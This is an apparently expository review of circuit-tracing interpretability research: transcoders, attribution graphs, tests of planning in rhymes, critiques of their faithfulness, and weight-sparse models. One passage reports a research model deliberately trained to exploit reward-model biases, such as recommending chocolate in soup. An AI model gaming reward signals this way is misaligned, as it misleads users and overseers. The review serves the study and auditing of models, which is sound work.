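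Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in an explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer of a smaller research model gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The average path from input to output shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

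The second step adapts the transcoder to one prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt exactly. Because the error nodes guarantee this, the match is not evidence that the original model computes its answer the same way.

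With attention and normalisation fixed, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The direct effect of a source node s on a target feature t is therefore a simple product:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these nodes feed a feature that promotes "Austin":

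| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Country" feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.6 |

The total is 3.5. If the threshold is 3, the feature is active with strength 3.5. Without the "Texas" feature the total would be 1.5, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.3, so the feature is active only when both inputs are, even though the edges only add their contributions.

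The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total going into its target. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 of 4.5, or 44%. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies half the input to the "Austin" logit, this path has a strength of 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. A node's influence is the summed strength of all its paths to the output, and pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. With the default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

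Finally, a researcher labels the remaining features and groups those with similar roles by hand. For example, the smaller research model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" using three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three features as one group. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

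Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to the tokens it did. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction between the "antonym" and "large" features seemed to work by changing where heads attend. The graph could not show this interaction, and Lindsey and colleagues described the case as a kind of counterexample to their method.

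Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself. They settle the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Part of the agreement between the graph and the test results is automatic, because the procedure holds the early layers at values that follow from the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

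### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The graph contains the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word and concept "capital" activate a "say a capital" group of features, which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features both activate features that promote "Austin". Some of the "capital" features are quite general, and one also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province.

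The circuit has shortcuts too. "Texas" and "say a capital" also raise the "Austin" logit directly, and some "Dallas" features have positive connections to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step and shortcut reasoning coexist. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is less careful and describes the model as combining separate facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although a direct link from Dallas to Austin could well be a memorised association.

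The researchers tested the route by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. These results are consistent with two separate inputs contributing to "Austin".

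The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers traced the same question about Oakland and found its "California" features. They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the Dallas prompt points to Sacramento, so the later part of the model must be able to take a state and produce its capital, which a single memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not do.

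The swap does not measure how much the "Texas" step normally contributes compared with the shortcut, because the researchers chose the strength of the injected features. Some swaps needed a stronger injection, mainly when the replacement was not a US state, and the researchers suggest that the features for these replacements fit less naturally into the circuit. But the basic result does not depend on transcoders, since Arora and colleagues got a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary neurons.

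The Dallas graph also includes a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" just before the model outputs it. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features and suspected that they regulate confidence, much as Wang and colleagues had speculated about the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the second case, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, its researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, with one path ensuring that the last word rhymed and another ensuring that it made sense.

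The graph for "rabbit" instead ran through the newline token between the two lines. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the second line's last word.

Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline led Haiku to write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers also took a feature for "green" from another poem and injected it at each token in turn while suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit". The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

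Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the early choice of a last word affected the words leading up to it by tracing the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording at this point to suit "habit". When they resampled the whole line 500 times per experiment, its structure changed along with its last word.

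They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the resulting lines ended with the injected word. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced the line "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", which suggests that the features can represent an idea as well as a particular word.

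These injections show that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the newline, but the researchers supplied the word, and the new line often no longer rhymed. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence about what Haiku does by itself, because the model had chosen that word itself. That evidence comes mainly from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model does not always plan.

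### Planning in open models

Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder. Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, began with a definition based on the couplet study. (Ameisen was also the lead author of the paper on attribution graphs.) They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a word that meets two conditions:

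- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

The second condition rules out cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" and output it two tokens later, but it would write "is" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen also reject the common practice of inferring a plan whenever researchers can decode a future word from the activations. Researchers could also decode the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting requires no planning.

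In tests of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after it would be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. That model's graph contained features for "accountant" that activated features promoting "an".

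Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", the more common article. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the "accountant" features do more than raise the score of "an" directly. This supports the second condition over a distance of one word.

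On couplets, by contrast, the larger models' graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line, though the models rhymed more than half the time. Partway through the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and led the model to attend to the end of the first line. The model copied features for the rhyming sound from there, and these features later promoted a suitable word.

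To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyming features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the earlier words in the steered lines did not lead up to it any better. In a few couplets, however, the larger models had features that seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

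The position of the rhyme information also varies between models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at either position where the feature is active can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on the newline, and steering there does not change the rhyme. The two models are close in size, so size alone probably does not explain the difference.

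*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the closest test of the newline result, using four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyming word, injecting a feature for another word had a large effect at only one position, as in Haiku. But that position was almost always the last token of the prompt. Random features also had most of their effect there, though it was far smaller. An effect confined to one token is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself. The Haiku result suggests planning because the token came before the whole line.

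Jacopin also steered at the newline and let the models write the complete line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not match it. His choice of features may partly explain this result. He could not trace features back from a completed rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues had, so he selected features that directly promote a word, which may be the wrong ones for finding a plan.

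Jacopin therefore added a test that needs no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He then copied the entire newline activation from one poem into the other at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The test resembles the criterion in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which counts a position as an active planning site only if replacing the model's state there with the state from a prompt with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

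This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not plan its rhymes at the newline. Jacopin calls his results a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right, since Haiku is a far more capable model. His results and the Qwen results together show that a model can produce a rhyming couplet without the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they acknowledge that this is hard to quantify. All of their published cases come from these successes. They call the cases existence proofs that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They also say the selection is undoubtedly biased by what their tools can detect. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

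The diagrams of labelled groups leave out more than the pruned graphs do. Many features have roles that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring". In a sum, for example, some features only represent that the prompt is about mathematics, and others promote numbers in general. The model needs them to answer, but they do not explain which number it outputs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams omit such features. The Dallas diagram therefore has no faithfulness score. The interventions support particular links in it but do not show how much of the answer it accounts for.

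Reading the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues usually worked out the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Anthropic says the method would have to improve before anyone could apply it to the thousands of words that models write when they reason at length.

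These limits matter most for safety audits, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as a promising use. They warn that the method would very probably miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing suspicious should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

### The case for exploring first

The argument for working bottom-up depends on how often researchers find something in the graphs that they would not have thought to test. The couplet is a good example, because the team was looking for evidence that the model improvises its rhymes. But planning was also an obvious alternative, and Lindsey and colleagues present the two as the natural possibilities. They also concede that a researcher can find the token or layer where something happens by trying them all, so a top-down study could have discovered the role of the newline if somebody had thought planning was worth testing.

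Their study of invented facts found that Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar people or things suppress them. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan triggers this suppression, but the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

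The strongest example comes from a version of Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the auxiliary models that score answers during training. One of these biases favoured recipes that include chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that the pathway through features representing reward-model biases was weak, and that features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, promoted chocolate more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues inferred that training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is recipes. Without the graph, a researcher who knew about the training could have looked for the bias features, suppressed them, seen the answer change to "vegetables", and thought the explanation was confirmed.

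They also argue that a top-down researcher must run another test after every wrong guess, whereas exploring a new prompt takes comparatively little effort once a transcoder is trained. This argument is most persuasive for behaviour that nobody understands, and weaker if three out of four prompts yield no satisfying explanation.

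## Whether the traced model computes as the original does

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. The graph explains the original model only if both models work in the same way. But a transcoder can produce the same output as an MLP through different steps, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. The faithfulness score F cannot rule it out, because F only compares outputs.

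In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traced the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders, which only describe representations, to transcoders, which are meant to describe computation. He thought researchers, himself included, had underestimated the size of this change.

### Copying the output but not the method

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

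|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Transcoders that he trained on random inputs learned these same neurons. He then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole output. The original layer does not treat that input specially, but the transcoder learned this shortcut because activating one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

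Suppose, with invented weights, that this feature's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2. On the repeated input, the strength is 3 − 2 = 1, and the feature correctly writes 1 in all three places. If the first number rises to 1.1, the feature writes 1.1 in all three places, while the original layer changes only the value in the first place.

Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some of the others. He called the work very preliminary.

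*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the same property in six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the original's less closely than the Jacobians of a sparse set of the model's own neurons did, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the match.

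### The incentive to skip steps

Single-layer transcoders can diverge from the original model's computation only to a limited extent, because together they have to reproduce the model's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further, since a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that training rewards these transcoders for leaving out intermediate steps.

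The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

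If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0. The second layer therefore needs the results of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph of this transcoder would show the inputs determining the answer directly. Ordinary per-layer transcoders kept the original model's two steps.

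The sparsity penalty explains the difference. Ameisen and colleagues' version depends on a feature's strength multiplied by the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore rises less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a separate feature does.

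In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that several layers merely repeat, so some shift towards early layers is expected, and neither result proves that the transcoder skipped a step.

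The researchers also compared graphs for the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph relied mostly on features for individual tokens, which suggested pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had invented. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, so it probably left out a general mechanism. But the two sets of transcoders came from different groups, so differences in training may partly explain why the graphs differed. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not be sure which graph was right without knowing the true circuit.

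In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder gives the wrong answer, because he cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange, who had proposed the research question, replied that two multiplication methods can differ even if they give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Another reader asked whether the missing step matters if one layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task. A third reader had tried one of the proposed remedies, which penalizes each layer's output directions separately, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers in a Qwen 3 model.

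Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this problem in the Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer transcoder replaced a long chain of features in which those for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it by omitting that reinforcement.

### How large the measured gaps are

Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for their 18-layer research model without the error nodes that guarantee an exact match on the traced prompt. Even with their best cross-layer transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This figure understates agreement on ordinary text, because the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6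 billion parameters, on its own prompts. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompts were.

Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

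Longer paths help explain why the second gap is so much larger. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence (0.8 × 0.8) is traceable after two steps, but only 41% after four. A transcoder can therefore get a better replacement score by wrongly skipping a step.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The number of active features also affects these scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs. The one that reconstructed activations least accurately had the second-best replacement score because it used 452 features per token, while the best design used 360.

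On some prompts, the errors hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the original model and compared the changes in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

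A broader test compared how the internal states of the original model and of the replacement model with its error nodes responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, the directions became less similar, and the sizes of the responses diverged much more. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but their responses to changes were, if anything, slightly less accurate, so matching outputs more often does not guarantee that a transcoder is a better guide to how the model works.

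### Why a head looked where it did

Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they can miss the main step of a computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the main step in an induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Their interventions also missed this step, because they held the attention patterns at their original values.

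Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. Both are linear functions of the residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder can write as a sum of features. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

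Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current position, gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier position, the vectors d are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The features in the largest terms made the head attend to the earlier position.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

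For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to "B". The new analysis recovered the missing step by finding heads that attend to features for correct answers, which were active on "1945". Moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. When the question about the opposite of "small" was in French, features for "opposite" in the query helped to direct the heads that turn "small" into "large". Suppressing those features made Haiku give synonyms of "small".

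The number of possible routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so Kamath and colleagues put autoencoder features at every layer. This makes the edges through MLPs nonlinear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders. The terms also explain the attention score at one position at a time, but attention depends on competition between positions, and researchers still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

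*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. After this training, explaining 90% of the attention-related influence in ten graphs took about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions and less than a third as many heads as before. However, those graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have used its attention differently.

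### What an intervention can prove

When researchers test a graph on the original model, some of the agreement is automatic because they fix part of the model's computation in advance. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding a change at each of them during a normal run could count the same effect several times. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching, in which they calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model respond.

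Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. The edge from A to B is the product of A's strength and fixed weights. If researchers suppress A and hold the MLPs fixed up to the layer where B reads its input, B must fall by exactly the predicted amount, because the intervention repeats the same multiplication. Only the later effects on C and the token test the graph. In the Dallas example, a fall in "Texas" when researchers suppress "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence to the extent that the link between the two is direct. The correlation of 0.72 probably also includes some guaranteed effects, because those ablations held the MLPs fixed for up to two layers after the feature.

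Ameisen and colleagues also searched for the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Like the choice of strength, this search makes the size of an effect a poor guide to how much a feature contributes when the model runs normally.

Researchers can still use interventions to correct a plausible label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to "green" and promote similar tokens. Both are active when the model is asked for the colour of grass, but only suppressing the first changes the answer, which becomes "Red". The second feeds into features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in programming. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue. Without such tests, the two features are hard to tell apart. For ten similar groups of features, Claude Opus 4.7 used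 the texts that activated each candidate to try to identify the feature that affected the answer. The correct feature had an average rank of 0.457, where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5. Information about the features that each candidate feeds into improved this to 0.355 at best.

Another problem, which Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023, is that patching one direction of an activation can change the output through a path that the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though a later component would respond if it changed. A researcher tests the diagonal direction, which weights both coordinates equally, by copying its value from the France run into the Italy run. This adds 1 to both coordinates and changes the activation from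 (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output may then change to "Paris", and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model stores the country along the diagonal. The patch takes the country information from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output by moving the second coordinate away from 0, which never happens in normal use.

Injecting a transcoder feature carries some of the same risk, especially at unusual strengths. The risk seems smaller for the swap from Texas to California, because the injected features came from a real prompt about Oakland and produced the specific answer "Sacramento".

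### A test against a known circuit

Researchers can also check the method on a task whose mechanism they already partly understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and others had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had also analysed this circuit.

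Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and its replacement model predicted tokens with 59% accuracy. The researchers used the 1711 prompt to select influential features, then measured how each one affected every possible answer for about 100 starting years. Many of the features were clearly relevant. The strongest input to the answer "18" came from a feature that responds to later dates in texts full of years, including one in Roman numerals.

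However, this feature did not adjust to the starting year as the known neurons do. It suppressed answers below about 12 and favoured those above 60, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers between about 10 and 30.

Many narrow features of the second kind could together produce the right behaviour, with different ones active for different years. The transcoder would then be useful for predicting the answer but misleading about what the individual neurons do. The comparison is also limited because the researchers chose the features from a single prompt, picked the clearest ones by hand, and measured each feature's direct effect on the answer, which leaves out its effects through other features. The replication is therefore better evidence that the method finds relevant features than that it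 correctly describes what each one contributes.

### Can imitation reveal a mechanism?

The philosophers Šekrst and Geld put the general objection more sharply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). The paper is mainly about a newer tool that translates activations into English, but it also discusses transcoders. In their view, a graph first of all explains a substitute for the model, which they compare to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. If researchers accept the substitute because its outputs match the original model's, they cannot rule out that it uses a different mechanism, even when every part of it is readable.

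Transcoders have to match the output of every MLP as well as the final answer, which excludes many alternative computations but not all. In the XOR example, the cross-layer transcoder matched both layers perfectly and still left out the second step.

Intervening on the original model provides a better reply, and Šekrst and Geld accept much of it. In the Dallas experiment, researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features. Both sets came from the transcoder, but the intervention was on Haiku itself, which then answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that misrepresented Haiku's computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the test reduces the problem without removing it, because the researchers could manipulate only the features the transcoder had identified. If Haiku had still answered "Austin", that would have been strong evidence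 against the explanation. But "Sacramento" would be equally expected if Haiku takes further steps between the state and its capital that the transcoder skips.

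## Models trained with few weights so that circuits stay small

A transcoder imitates a trained network whose connections are hard to follow, and the imitation can work differently from the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead changed the network itself, training small transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can follow them one by one.

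### Training and pruning

In an ordinary transformer, an MLP neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

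To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that reached a loss of 0.15 on each task, equivalent to giving the right token a (geometric) average probability of 86%. The nodes in this search are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. Like edge pruning, the search trains masks, here one per node and either on or off, to minimise

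task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of a node. A node that is off stays at its mean activation over the training text.

Gao and colleagues preferred this average to activations from a paired prompt because a search using those activations would miss nodes that do the same thing on both prompts. In one task, for example, the two prompts share a variable name, so the search would miss the nodes that copy it.

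### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the position with the strongest key, which is the opening mark. It copies the mark's type from there, and the sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

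The components in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that someone could find it bottom-up, by following the weights without a dataset for the task. They were less hopeful about a second circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components they left out of their description have another 1,217.

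The bracket circuit, however, gave a better test of the explanation. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so if the explanation is right, the model will wrongly close it with one bracket instead of two. Similarly, an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list with two brackets instead of one.

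Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full, unpruned model made them. This is much stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may compute an average too, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The researchers interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warned that careless use of this step can hide superposition.

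### Circuit size, cost and bridges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training text equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Performance on the task dropped severely when the researchers ablated a circuit's nodes and kept the rest of the model. Making a model of fixed size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

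Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form blocks, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside the group accepts to get clean circuits.

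To get around this problem, the group proposes training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connecting the two with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also uses hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other at some layer, and rewards them for matching the dense model's output.

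In one test, the researchers took the sparse model's channel that records the type of quotation mark, calculated the change from double to single, and passed that change through the bridge to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A new line should follow "return True", whereas "while True" needs a colon. A similar edit raised the probability of a colon after "return True", but less steeply.

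Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results show that the dense model contains information about the quotation mark that the bridge can locate and change, but not that the dense layers compute this information the way the sparse layers do. Transcoders have the same limitation, since a transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. The hybrid runs partly address this limitation because they require the two models to match at every layer, not just at the end.

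### Mechanisms created by pruning

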